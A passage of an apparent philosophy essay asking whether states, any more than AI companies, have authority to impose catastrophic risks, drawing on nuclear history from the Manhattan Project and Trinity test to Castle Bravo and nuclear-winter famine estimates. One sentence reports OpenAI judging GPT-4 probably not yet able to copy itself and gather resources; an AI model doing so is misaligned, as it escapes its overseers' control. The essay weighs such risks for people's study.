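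She also considered and rejected an early version of the argument from risk, on which a lone individual may not provoke reprisals against his compatriots without their consent. Feldman thinks that her criticisms mostly concern consent and so do not apply to his own argument, which requires only participation. He also gives a say to some of the people in the country under attack, whom the earlier version leaves out. This does not fully answer her. People whom a government is massacring may have no fair procedure available, and Feldman's requirement that they at least try to consult each other amounts to very little when they cannot communicate. Feldman accepts that in this situation they may defend themselves but not start a war, though the two would be hard to tell apart in a city under attack.

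Fabre's view could help an AI company only if building the model were an act of defence. A company might say that it is, because it must stay ahead of a dangerous rival, but it would then have to show that the threat is real, that its own model would reduce it, and that the danger to bystanders is proportionate. The bystanders in the 1% project are eight billion people, almost none of whom threaten anybody. A state that made the same argument would have to meet the same conditions.

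## Whether nuclear states had their own citizens' authority

By Feldman's test, a state that runs a civilisation-scale risk does better than a company only if the people at risk have had a real say. Several nuclear states are democracies, so it is easy to assume that their citizens had one. We can check by asking, for each decision, who knew about it, who voted on it, and when the government told the public. (For the Soviet Union, China and North Korea the answer is plain enough.)

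### Five secret programmes

In late 1941 President Roosevelt left broad decisions about uranium to a Top Policy Group of five men. The US Department of Energy's history, *The Manhattan Project*, lists them as Vice President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, the Army's chief of staff George Marshall, and the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant. Only Wallace held elected office. *The Manhattan Project* records that Roosevelt approved full-scale plants on 28 December 1942. The government eventually spent more than $2 billion.

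Congress, which then had 531 members, had to supply the money. In 1944 it authorised $800 million through an innocuous clause whose purpose only eight legislators knew, according to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, though other accounts say seven. The leaders who knew told their colleagues that the spending was for the war effort and should not be questioned, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*.

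Some members questioned it anyway. In *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, Patterson (1945) described "growing restlessness and impatience" in Congress over a project that employed 120,000 people and had no official explanation. Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, had told a House subcommittee in closed session that the project had cost $1.2 billion so far, and had declined to answer several other questions. Albert Engel, a congressman on the military appropriations subcommittee, said it was his duty to find out what the money was for and threatened to demand an investigation. Patterson told Engel and two colleagues that he himself did not know the nature of the project. He then advised Stimson to show Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy Engel "for the time being".

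Harry Truman had also asked questions as head of a Senate committee on war spending. The War Department refused to let his committee visit the plant in Washington state, and Stimson persuaded him to drop the inquiry. Truman became vice president in January 1945 and still did not learn what the project was. He got his first full briefing on 25 April, thirteen days after Roosevelt's death made him president. *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (Groves, 1945), written two days earlier in preparation for the briefing, estimated that each bomb would equal 5,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT.

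On 1 June an advisory group called the Interim Committee met executives from DuPont, Tennessee Eastman, Westinghouse and Union Carbide, according to *The Manhattan Project*. These four executives probably knew more about the bomb than almost anyone in Congress. The U.S. Army Center of Military History's *Decision To Use the Atomic Bomb* finds that no responsible official questioned whether the United States would use the weapon once it had one.

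The first atomic bomb was developed in wartime, when Germany might have been building one too. Britain's government did not have that excuse in January 1947, when Clement Attlee and five other ministers decided to build a bomb. Margaret Gowing's official history, *Independence and Deterrence* (1974), describes how Attlee left out the two economic ministers who had objected to the cost of an earlier stage, and did not take the decision to the full Cabinet. Parliament learned of it in May 1948, when the minister of defence mentioned atomic weapons in a brief answer to an arranged question. When Winston Churchill returned to office in 1951, he was surprised to find how much Attlee had spent without telling the House of Commons.

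Chevaline was an upgrade to Britain's Polaris missiles, meant to get their warheads past the defences around Moscow. *Britain and the Chevaline Project* (John Baylis and Kristan Stoddart, 2003) traces the project, which Conservative and Labour governments continued through the 1970s. Labour's October 1974 manifesto renounced any move towards a new generation of strategic nuclear weapons, but ministers could say that Chevaline only improved an old one. Voters could not judge that claim because they did not know about Chevaline until the defence secretary, Francis Pym, revealed it in January 1980. By then, its expected cost had reached about £1 billion.

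South Africa's white-minority government built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the programme to parliament in March 1993. According to a later account by Waldo Stumpf, who ran the country's Atomic Energy Corporation, a handful of ministers and officials made the decisions. Most South Africans could not have voted on the programme even if the government had announced it.

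Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons. The historian Avner Cohen reconstructed the origins of this policy in *Israel and the Bomb* (1998). In December 1960 David Ben-Gurion told the Israeli parliament that the reactor at Dimona was for peaceful purposes. Shimon Peres wrote in his memoirs that private donors abroad had covered half the reactor's cost, so the project escaped even budgetary scrutiny. The technician Mordechai Vanunu gave photographs of Dimona to a British newspaper in 1986, and an Israeli court sent him to prison for 18 years.

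| Programme | Who knew | Who voted | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1941–45 | The president, a few officials, seven or eight legislators, senior scientists and contractors | Congress, on money under other headings | August 1945, after Hiroshima |
| British bomb, 1947 | Six ministers and some officials | Nobody outside the committee | May 1948 |
| Chevaline, 1970s | A few ministers and officials in successive governments | Parliament, on defence budgets that did not disclose it | January 1980 |
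| South African bombs, 1970s–1989 | A few ministers and officials | Nobody | March 1993, after the government had dismantled them |
| Israeli weapons, 1950s onwards | Prime ministers and a small circle | Nobody, on the weapons as such | From leaks, chiefly in 1986; no official confirmation |

None of these programmes began with a public decision. The British case is perhaps the most troubling of the five because Attlee led a well-functioning democracy at peace, with a large majority in Parliament, and could have asked for approval.

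### The Trinity calculation

The citizens in these cases did not know that their governments were building bombs. Americans also did not know that there was, for a time, a possibility that the first test would destroy the world.

In 1942 a small group of physicists met at Berkeley to discuss how a bomb might work. Edward Teller asked what an atomic explosion would do to the air. Most of the atmosphere is nitrogen, and at a high enough temperature two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy. If that energy heated the neighbouring air enough to make it fuse as well, the reaction might spread around the planet. Robert Oppenheimer took a train to see his superior, Arthur Compton, who was on holiday by a lake in Michigan. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, report Compton's recollection that the two men agreed they needed experiments to rule it out. (Nautilus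 puts the journey in July 1943.)

Hans Bethe, who soon led the theory division at Los Alamos, sat down with the problem, found the reaction "incredibly unlikely", and quickly convinced both Teller and Oppenheimer, as he recalled in an interview with Horgan in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Wiescher and Langanke conclude that, without such data, the physicists could not call ignition impossible before they tested the bomb on 16 July 1945.

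Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a secret report dated August 1946. Fusion in the air can spread only if each newly heated region gains more energy from fusion than it loses. The region loses energy because its hot electrons give off X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. The three men did not know the true reaction rate, so they assumed a very high one, roughly as if every high-energy collision between nitrogen nuclei caused a reaction. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin shrank as the air got hotter, and at a little over 100 billion degrees the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains.

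No bomb of the time could have heated enough air to that temperature. By the report's figures, heating a sphere of air about a hundred metres across would have taken the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of material, and the Trinity bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the report's main finding that no self-propagating chain of reactions "is likely to be started". The historian Alex Wellerstein notes on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog that the report ends less confidently. The three physicists allowed for a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and they called further work "highly desirable" because their argument was complex and lacked experimental support.

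Häggström presents this ending as a warning that the project already had when it went ahead with Trinity, but the report is dated thirteen months after the test. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier report in 1943, but Wellerstein has seen only references to it. His other evidence suggests that they were less sure in 1945. In October of that year, Teller wrote to Enrico Fermi that the risks had been greater at the first test because the conclusions then rested on "longer extrapolations from known facts". As Wellerstein points out, Teller was trying to make the hydrogen bomb sound safe by comparison, so he may have exaggerated.

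Accounts differ on how worried the scientists were. Before the test, Fermi took bets on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere, which Bethe understood as a joke to relieve the tension. Future and Cosmos (2018) quotes Daniel Ellsberg's book *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), according to which Fermi did not accept Bethe's assurance that ignition was impossible. The flash lasted much longer than Conant had expected, and he thought for a moment that the atmosphere had caught fire.

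It is hard to find anyone who decided to accept this risk on the public's behalf. Compton and Oppenheimer chose to continue in 1942 while others did the calculations, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the project for the Army, approved the test. According to a reader's comment on the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, Ellsberg found no evidence that the scientists ever took the question to civilian authorities. That cannot be quite right if those authorities include Conant, who belonged to the Top Policy Group and clearly knew. But Stimson and Truman already knew about the bomb, so telling them about the calculation would not have compromised security. Adolf Hitler did discuss a similar worry with his armaments minister, Albert Speer, who had asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction might continue without limit and had not received a clear answer. According to Nautilus, Germany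 neglected the bomb for other reasons.

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in a Sunday newspaper supplement. She reported that he had decided in advance to stop if the chance of catastrophe was greater than three in a million, and the calculation supposedly came out slightly lower. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller, but it may not matter much which is correct. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, notes that the 1946 report contains no probability and no basis for deriving one. Bethe told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made up the number "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. According to Nautilus, it is doubtful how much of the interview took place at all, because many of Compton's quotations match his own memoir almost word for word.

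Yet Compton never corrected Buck's story, and Kent infers that he probably said something of the kind and meant it. If so, one physicist thought that a risk of three in a million was about the most the world should bear for an Allied bomb. With 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that is about 7,000 expected deaths. The risk is also below the previous section's per-person threshold of one in 100,000, so that threshold would have left the decision with Compton. This is another reason to want a separate limit on total loss.

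Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in physics, raised the problem again before the underwater tests of 1946. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but wrote that to an outsider the case for running "even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" looked very weak. The fear proved groundless. The government later built an accelerator at Oak Ridge to measure the nitrogen reaction, without telling the young physicists who used it what the data were for. The true rate was lower than the 1946 report had assumed. Fallout from the Trinity test, however, did harm people downwind. *Congress Must Expand Support for Downwinders* (Kimball, 2024) describes how it spread across dozens of states, and some of those it harmed are still seeking compensation.

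The public had no more say in the Trinity test than it would have had if DuPont had run the test on its own initiative, with the same physicists and the same calculation, and told nobody. Häggström compares Trinity with OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2023, when the company judged that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources, but said the risks needed further research. OpenAI at least published its doubts alongside the model, whereas the physicists' report stayed classified until the 1970s.

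### Guardians and the launch order

In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), the political scientist Robert Dahl wrote that Americans had in effect adopted guardianship, Plato's idea that a few people with superior knowledge and virtue should rule everyone else. A democracy can delegate a question to experts if citizens keep final control and can take the question back. Dahl thought Americans had lost that control over nuclear weapons, and had come closer to surrendering their authority than to delegating it.

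He then asked whether the guardians were qualified. Nuclear strategy requires technical knowledge, but also judgements about how many lives to risk, whose lives, and for what purpose. Training in physics or strategy does not make anyone better at those judgements. Compton's limit is an example, whether or not he ever set it. Estimating the chance of igniting the air required a physicist, but physicists have no special insight into whether three in a million is too high.

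The natural objection is that most voters know very little about missiles. To address this, Dahl suggested in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989) that about a thousand randomly chosen citizens could study a difficult issue for perhaps a year and report their conclusions. Such a group could not run a war, but it could have considered whether Britain needed Chevaline. It could also consider how much risk from AI the public will accept, which companies now largely decide for themselves.

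A launch order leaves no time to seek citizens' approval. The president of the United States can order a nuclear attack without the agreement of Congress, the Cabinet or the secretary of defense. Officers confirm that the order comes from the president and may refuse it if it is illegal, but nobody can veto it for being unwise. This arrangement began partly as a restraint. After Nagasaki, Truman told his Cabinet that he had forbidden further atomic bombing without his express permission, which took the decision away from commanders in the field. Later presidents gave some of that authority back. Mal Warwick on Books recounts Ellsberg's claim that President Eisenhower delegated launch authority to his theatre commanders, who passed it further down, and that Ellsberg met an Air Force major in Korea who could have started a nuclear war after losing radio contact. Declassified documents support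 at least the claim that Eisenhower delegated launch authority to theatre commanders.

Elaine Scarry, a professor of English who writes about war and law, argues in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) that nuclear weapons cannot be reconciled with government by consent. A conventional war needs the cooperation of many people. The US Constitution requires Congress to declare it and soldiers have to fight it, and people can object or refuse at either stage. Nuclear weapons remove both checks because they allow a few people to kill millions without asking anyone. Scarry cites Richard Nixon's remark that he could go into his office and pick up a telephone, and in 25 minutes 70 million people would be dead.

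Scarry probably gives too much weight to soldiers' consent. Conscript armies killed tens of millions of people in the two world wars, and men who refused to fight often went to prison or worse. She also relies on an unusual reading of the Second Amendment, as a guarantee that military power stays spread across the population. Her point about Congress is stronger, because it depends only on the text of the Constitution and the fact that a president can start a nuclear war before Congress can meet.

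But this objection is to the procedure for launching weapons, which a government could change. Congress could forbid the president to use nuclear weapons first without a declaration of war, as some members have proposed. The country would still have an arsenal, and the question of who had authorised it would remain.

### Whether later votes made up for the secrecy

Defenders of the nuclear states can argue that the public has approved the programmes since, even though they began without consent. Americans learned about the bomb in August 1945, and a Gallup poll that month found that 85% approved of its use. Congress openly debated the control of atomic energy when it passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, and voters elected Truman in 1948. Later voters also had the facts about the hidden funding. When the *New York Times* presented them as a discovery in 2024, the historian Barton Bernstein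 objected, in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *How Not to Do History by the New York Times* (2024), that little in the story was new.

The law of agency is a useful guide here. If an agent signs a contract without permission, the person he acts for can ratify it afterwards and make it binding. Ratification normally counts only if that person knows the important facts and is free to refuse.

Some present arsenals meet this standard fairly well. The House of Commons voted by 472 to 117 in July 2016 to replace Britain's nuclear submarines, after decades in which the parties openly fought elections over them. Arms Control Association's *Congress Endorses New Nuclear Weapon* reports that Congress granted $52 million for engineering work on a new version of the B61 bomb, and that some members resisted retiring an older, larger one. This is ordinary budget politics, with disagreement and a public record.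 Congressional oversight is still patchy, however. Garamendi (2026), himself a member of Congress, credits Congress in *How Congress Can Stop Worrying and Learn to Govern the Bomb* with an active role in overseeing nuclear weapons only "at times".

The reply is much weaker for the other cases. British voters did not know Chevaline existed when they voted in October 1974 and May 1979, so those elections could not have approved it. South Africa's government disclosed its weapons only after dismantling them, which left voters nothing to approve. Even in Britain and the United States, the early secret decisions changed what voters could later choose. By 1948 an arms race had begun, so an American who disliked the bomb had to decide whether to disarm in the middle of it rather than whether to start it.

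If a government secretly builds a wasteful missile, voters can find out and vote the government out, but if the Trinity test had ignited the atmosphere, no voters would have been left. Later generations can forgive Compton and Oppenheimer only because the calculation that it wouldn't ignite was right. Someone certain to lose the bet could have made the same promise to ask for approval afterwards. Ratification may therefore cover the continued possession of an arsenal, but it can't cover a single act that might leave nobody to ratify it, including a training run that might end in human extinction.

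### Approved secrecy and the powers of an office

Perhaps the public can approve secrecy in advance, as the political theorist Dennis Thompson discusses in "Democratic Secrecy" (1999). He starts from the problem that democracy requires citizens to know what their government does, yet some policies fail if everyone knows about them. For example, a police force cannot announce which unmarked cars it drives, but citizens can still debate whether the police should have such cars, under what rules, and who should check on them. Thompson concludes that a government may keep a secret only if the decision to allow that kind of secrecy was itself public.

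This seems right, and it justifies a lot of nuclear secrecy. Voters have good reason to let their government hide the positions of submarines and the designs of warheads. It is less clear how far that permission extends. Americans in 1942 knew that their government was at war and kept military secrets, and most would surely have approved of secret work on new weapons. That approval could include a bomb of unprecedented size, but it is much harder to believe that it included a risk to the whole atmosphere that the government had never told them about.

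Israel's nuclear policy comes nearer to Thompson's standard than Attlee's committee did, because Israelis know that their government is keeping a secret. Most assume that their country has the bomb, and polls have generally found support for the official silence about it. Cohen nevertheless argues in *The Worst-Kept Secret* (2010) that the silence damages Israeli democracy, because censorship and taboo prevent a proper debate about both the weapons and the silence. If he is right, Israelis have got used to the policy more than they have approved it. Chevaline fails the standard for a simpler reason, which is that citizens cannot debate whether to allow a secret when their government has misled them about what it is doing.

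Another reply is that a government can have its citizens' authority for a policy they never approved. Voters choose a president or parliament, the constitution gives that office power over defence, and this authority covers what the office-holder does in secret. Attlee had won an election, and Truman became president under the normal rules, although nobody had elected him to that office and the bomb project had been kept secret from him while he was vice president.

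Most government business depends on the general authority that comes with elected office, since nobody could hold a vote on every purchase of rifles. But a general authority does not usually extend to the most extreme acts it might be read to cover. Company directors, for example, can make most decisions without asking shareholders, but in most American states they need a shareholder vote to merge the company or sell nearly all its assets. Citizens' claim to be asked about a risk to their lives seems at least as strong as shareholders' claim to be asked about a merger. The argument from elected office is also insufficient in the Trinity case, because nobody has shown that the elected office-holder knew there was a question to decide.

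### What companies can take from the precedent

The nuclear states mostly lacked their citizens' authority when they began their weapons programmes, and some acquired part of it later. An AI company might argue that it is unfair to hold a private firm to a standard that states did not meet, since governments endangered everyone without asking and most people now put up with the result.

The complaint has some force against a critic who says that states have always had a permission that companies lack. That critic can no longer cite the Manhattan Project or Attlee's committee, and has to argue instead from what a state could do if it asked its people properly. But the complaint does not justify the company. If six ministers had no authority to commit Britain to the bomb, a company does not gain authority by following their example. The nuclear states' failure means that neither companies nor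 governments can use them as a precedent, including any government that proposes a Manhattan Project for AI.

The British vote of 2016 shows that a state can seek approval for weapons it has already built. But a ministry or firm planning a training run with a serious chance of killing everyone would have to seek approval before starting it.

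## Whether a state's authority covers people abroad and in the future

In 2016 the House of Commons, representing some 65 million people, gave Britain's government about as good a mandate for nuclear weapons as any state has had. But a nuclear war could starve people on every continent, and people in Brazil and Nigeria are not represented in the Commons. Even if a state has authority from its own citizens, that leaves open what authority it has over everyone else.

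### The arithmetic of a national mandate

The United States had about 347 million people in mid-2025, or 4.2% of the world's 8.23 billion, according to the United Nations estimates in TRT Haber's *Türkiye, dünyanın en kalabalık 18. ülkesi oldu* (2026). Many of them are children or foreign nationals and cannot vote. The winner of the 2024 presidential election received votes from about 77 million people, less than 1% of humanity.

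Even if American democracy were perfect and every resident had agreed to the 1% project from the swap test, about 77 million of its 80 million expected deaths would be among people abroad who had no part in the decision. If a Californian company decided alone, the share of humanity without a say would rise from about 96% to nearly 100%. Those extra 4% are a lot of people, and their claim to a say matters. But the objection that the company has no authority from the people it endangers applies almost as strongly to the US government.

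India has the largest population of any state, but even a mandate from everyone in India would leave out 82% of humanity. The nine nuclear states together have roughly 46% of the world's people, so a joint decision by all nine would still leave out more than four billion people.

### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The bomb's designers expected about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the fuel would hardly react. Radioactive coral dust fell on Rongelap, an inhabited atoll to the east, where children played in it. American forces evacuated 28 of their own servicemen from another atoll the next day, but did not collect the people of Rongelap until 3 March. Many of the islanders had burns and lost their hair, and some later developed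 thyroid tumours.

The dust also fell on a Japanese tuna boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, which was outside the danger zone the United States had announced. All 23 crew members got radiation sickness, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September.

American voters had a better chance to judge this programme than the wartime bomb, because Truman had announced in January 1950 that the country would work on a hydrogen bomb, and a presidential election had taken place since. But the islanders could not vote in American elections, although the United States had governed the Marshall Islands as a United Nations trust territory since 1947. The trusteeship agreement let it use the islands for military purposes but also required it to protect the inhabitants' health. In 1946 the United States had moved the people of Rongelap away for tests of bombs several hundred times weaker than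 Bravo, but it did not move them for Bravo itself.

In 1946 a US naval officer asked the people of Bikini to give up their atoll for nuclear tests, which he said were for the good of mankind. Their leader agreed, but President Truman had already approved the plan, and the islanders could hardly have refused the navy that had just taken the islands from Japan. In April 1954 a group of Marshallese petitioned the United Nations to stop the tests. The UN's Trusteeship Council recommended precautions but let the United States decide whether more tests were necessary, and the United States resumed testing in the islands two years later.

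If a company had run Bravo with the same bomb and the same evacuation plan, the fishermen would have had the same complaint. The islanders' complaint would arguably have been weaker, because a company would not have promised to protect their health. The United States later paid compensation, which bears on its accountability but does not mean the islanders had agreed to the test.

### Famine in countries that took no part

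The Bravo test directly endangered a few hundred people, but a nuclear war could endanger billions outside the countries that fought it, mainly through hunger. Burning cities would produce soot. If enough of it rose above the weather, where rain could not wash it out, it would block sunlight for years and harvests would fail far from any explosion.

The best-known estimates of famine after a nuclear war come from a team that combined models of the climate, crops and fisheries. The team includes the climate scientists Alan Robock and Brian Toon, both quoted in the University of Colorado Boulder's *nuclear war would cause global famine and kill billions study finds* (2022).

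| War modelled | Soot (million tonnes) | People killed directly | People without food at the end of year two |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 weapons of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, 250 weapons of 100 kilotons | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| India and Pakistan, 500 weapons of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States, its allies, Russia and China, 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

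These figures come from a model in which international food trade stops, people finish their stored food by the end of the first year, and they eat half of the grain now fed to livestock. Each country then feeds as many people as it can at 1,911 calories a day, and the rest get nothing. The model leaves out greenhouses, hardier crops and other ways farmers might adapt.

The last column includes people in the countries at war, but we can calculate a minimum for everyone else. The seven countries under attack in the largest war had about 2.2 billion inhabitants in 2010, the model's base year. Even if all of them were without food, more than 3 billion people in other countries would be too. The same calculation for the 500-weapon war gives at least a billion people without food outside India and Pakistan.

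Later studies give reasons for both more and less optimism about food supplies. Rivers, Hinge and colleagues (2024), in *Food system adaptation and maintaining trade could mitigate global famine*, assumed the same 150 million tonnes of soot and found that the world might be able to feed everyone if trade continued and countries quickly expanded production of foods that need less sun and warmth, such as seaweed. But Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025), in *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, found that many countries would lose between half and all of their food imports after a loss of sunlight this large. A neutral country that imports its grain would therefore depend on foreign governments' decisions about both whether to fight and whether to keep exporting.

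The amount of soot is also disputed. *Extinction of the human species* contrasts the high estimates with those of Reisner and colleagues, who predict less soot and milder effects. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) gives no death toll, because uncertainty builds up at every step from the explosion to the harvest. According to the report, a state is more likely to use about half its arsenal than all of it. The largest war in the table uses 4,400 weapons, more than all the nuclear states have deployed today. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) still cites the range of 0.26 to 5.3 billion deaths.

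Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, writes that university scientists have mostly predicted severe cooling, while scientists at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons have mostly doubted it. He suspects that institutional interests explain part of the split. A UN panel is expected to report in 2027. Until then, Brazilians who want to know whether a nuclear war would starve them have to rely partly on research by a nuclear state's weapons designers, much as the public relies on AI companies to test their own models.

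### Who should have a say

The all-affected principle holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The political philosopher Robert Goodin defended a broad version in "Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives" (2007). He started from the boundary problem, which is that a democracy cannot decide by vote who its voters are, because it would first have to know who may vote on it. In most countries, historical events determined the answer. Goodin thinks that shared territory matters mainly because people who live near each other usually affect each other's interests.

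The principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a vote on it is hard to apply exactly. A legislature's vote on a nuclear test at Bikini affects many islanders if it passes and none if it fails, so we would need to know the result before we knew who could vote. Goodin therefore gives a vote to everyone whom any possible decision might affect. Since a legislature could in theory take up almost any question, he concludes that almost everyone in the world should have a vote on almost everything.

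Many people take that as a refutation, and it does look absurd for hairdressers' licences in Ohio. But it is not a good objection for the 1% project, which threatens everyone on Earth equally, so any plausible version of the principle would include them all. Nuclear weapons are a harder case because the danger is uneven. Australia might still be able to feed itself after the largest war in the table, and the Bravo test was far more dangerous to people on Rongelap than to people in Ohio. Equal votes would not have helped the islanders much, since 160 million Americans could have outvoted them. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey have proposed giving people a say in proportion to what they stand to lose. That would suit the islanders better, though it is hard to see who would measure the stakes.

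According to a rival view, only the people a government rules should have a vote, so the people of Rongelap should have had one and the Japanese fishermen should not. But the fishermen had a right not to be irradiated even without a vote in American elections. Feldman's argument about war also rests only on physical security, so someone who thinks that states owe foreigners no share of their wealth can still accept it. He grants that Afghans did not elect the US Congress that authorised the invasion of their country. He calls this less than ideal, but still counts the decision as public because many of the other people at risk had elected Congress. That reply is much less convincing when only 4% of the people at risk elected the government. Feldman suggests that decisions about war may need global input, and perhaps international institutions.

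Goodin also considers two alternatives if a worldwide electorate is impractical. States could accept limits on what they do to outsiders, or compensate them for harm. Compensation makes sense for polluted fish but not for extinction, so only the limits would help here. They would apply to a government's AI training run as much as to a company's.

### Sovereigns as trustees

In "Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity" (2013), the international law scholar Eyal Benvenisti argues that states used to resemble owners of separate mansions but now resemble families with small apartments in one crowded building. He thinks a government may still put its own people first. But because it controls part of a world that everyone has to share, it must consider how its decisions affect outsiders, listen to them and give them reasons. It should also avoid harming them when this requires little sacrifice.

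The United States was legally a trustee at Bikini, and it failed to meet even this modest standard, since it could have moved the people of Rongelap before testing a bomb there. Today the standard would require a nuclear state to consider how its war plans would affect harvests in neutral countries, and to prefer targets that would produce less soot. It would also require the US government to hear from other countries before approving a dangerous AI training run.

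But giving Brazil a hearing is not the same as getting its consent, because the project could still go ahead over its objections. We also expect trustees to take risks only for the sake of the people they serve. Someone who manages a child's inheritance may invest it in shares, but not bet it to improve his own position. A state that runs the 1% project to stay ahead of its rivals is acting rather like a trustee who makes that bet.

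Companies can also describe themselves as trustees. OpenAI, for example, wrote in its 2018 charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Humanity appointed neither OpenAI nor the United States to this role. But a state's duty is harder to escape, because on Benvenisti's account it comes from the state's power over territory and resources, whereas a company can rewrite its charter. Foreigners therefore have a stronger complaint against a state that ignores them, though the state's duty to them does not entitle it to endanger them.

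### National self-protection

A government might reply that it needs no permission from foreigners to defend its own people. In 1996 the International Court of Justice found that using nuclear weapons would generally break international law, but it could not decide whether using them would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence in which a state's survival was at stake.

Self-defence is a good reason to endanger an attacker but a weaker one to endanger bystanders, and most of the people in the last column of the table would be bystanders. Suppose that an arsenal lowers each British resident's risk of death by one in 1,000 and raises everyone else's by one in 10,000. In expectation, it would save about 70,000 lives in Britain and cause about 816,000 deaths abroad. To justify the arsenal, the government would have to count a British life as worth nearly twelve foreign ones. We let governments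 favour their own citizens when choosing whom to help, as when they build hospitals, but few people think a government may kill twelve foreigners to save one citizen.

The real figures could be quite different. If nuclear deterrence has prevented a third world war, neutral countries have benefited too, and the arsenals might be justifiable to a Brazilian because they make her safer. This is a serious argument, but it depends on whether deterrence lowers the total danger, not on Britain's authority to act for its own citizens.

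People make the same defence of American AI when they argue that China will otherwise win the race. An American might find that persuasive even if the race raises the total risk slightly, because she cares who wins. A Kenyan would live with a foreign project either way. She might prefer one winner to the other, but the race is good for her only if it leaves her safer or better off than a joint halt would. A company that invokes national defence has a further difficulty, because the nation may not have asked it to provide any.

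### Treaties as acceptance

If governments can speak for their people, most of the world may already have accepted the nuclear arsenals. Some 190 states belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Almost all the other members have promised not to get nuclear weapons themselves.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty shows, at best, that other states conditionally accepted the five recognised nuclear arsenals. Those states promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and in return the five agreed to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. More than half a century later, all five still have their weapons. The treaty also provides no support for the other four arsenals, since India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Many of the governments that signed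 were dictatorships, so their signatures are poor evidence of what their people would accept. The claim that people abroad have accepted the risk is strongest for democratic allies such as Germany and Japan, which have chosen to rely on American weapons for their own defence.

Other states have said fairly clearly that they do not accept the risk. In 2017, 122 of them voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Ross describes its supporters as a bloc that explicitly rejects deterrence, partly because a nuclear winter would harm countries outside the war. By August 2022, 66 states had ratified it, according to the University of Colorado Boulder, but none of the nine nuclear states had.

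AI developers cannot claim even the conditional acceptance given in the 1968 treaty. At a summit in Britain in 2023, 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm, but they did not agree to let anyone run that risk. A state could try to negotiate such an agreement, whereas a company could not sign one on anybody's behalf, so the difference the treaty argument relies on is real. But until a state negotiates one, it has no more acceptance from abroad than a company has.

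### People not yet born

Foreigners could in principle vote, but future people cannot authorise anybody, and there will be a great many of them. The United Nations (2024) expects the world's population to grow to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. At roughly 130 million births a year, as many people as are alive now will be born within about sixty years.

If humanity survived a catastrophe, some people born later would still suffer from it. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation*, for example, estimates deaths from skin cancer over the hundred years after a nuclear war. Extinction would leave no later generations. Many philosophers think the loss of all those future lives would be terrible, but it is difficult to say that a state or a company has acted without the authority of people who will never exist. The complaint about authority can come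 only from people who are alive when someone takes the risk and from people born later who have to live with the result.

A lasting public institution might represent future people better than a company does. States can write protections for them into constitutions, and some have created offices to represent them. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016. Israel's parliament had a similar commissioner from 2001 to 2006, but the law excluded defence and foreign affairs from his remit, so it did not cover the country's nuclear weapons. Elections every few years also encourage politicians to plan only as far as the next one. A founder who controls his company for decades may well think further ahead, although nothing obliges him to.

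The better argument for the state is that its future citizens will inherit a vote in it. Ross reports that the United States expects its new Sentinel missile to remain in service until about 2075. An American who first votes that year will be born in 2057. She will have had no say in building the missile, but she will be able to vote for a government that scraps it. A Kenyan born in the same year will not have that vote, and nobody will get a vote in an AI company simply by being born where its products could harm them.

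This advantage lasts only as long as the state does. Dennis Thompson argued in 2010 that the living should act as trustees of the democratic process and leave future citizens at least as able to govern themselves as we are. That seems a sensible aim, since it doesn't require us to guess what they will want. An AI system that killed or permanently disempowered humanity would defeat that aim, whether a state or a company had trained the system.

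A state has very little claim to a special permission to impose risk on people outside its borders. A farmer in Kenya has not authorised the American government or a Californian company to put her life at risk, and the consent of 347 million Americans cannot substitute for hers. The American government can still negotiate with Kenya's, and owes it some duties that a company does not. But it could do that without owning the project, by agreeing with other countries on what Californian companies may build. The farmer therefore has a reason to want governments involved in AI, but no reason to accept a 1% risk of death just because a foreign government, rather than a foreign company, chose it for her.

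## Whether pursuing profit makes the risk greater or the act worse

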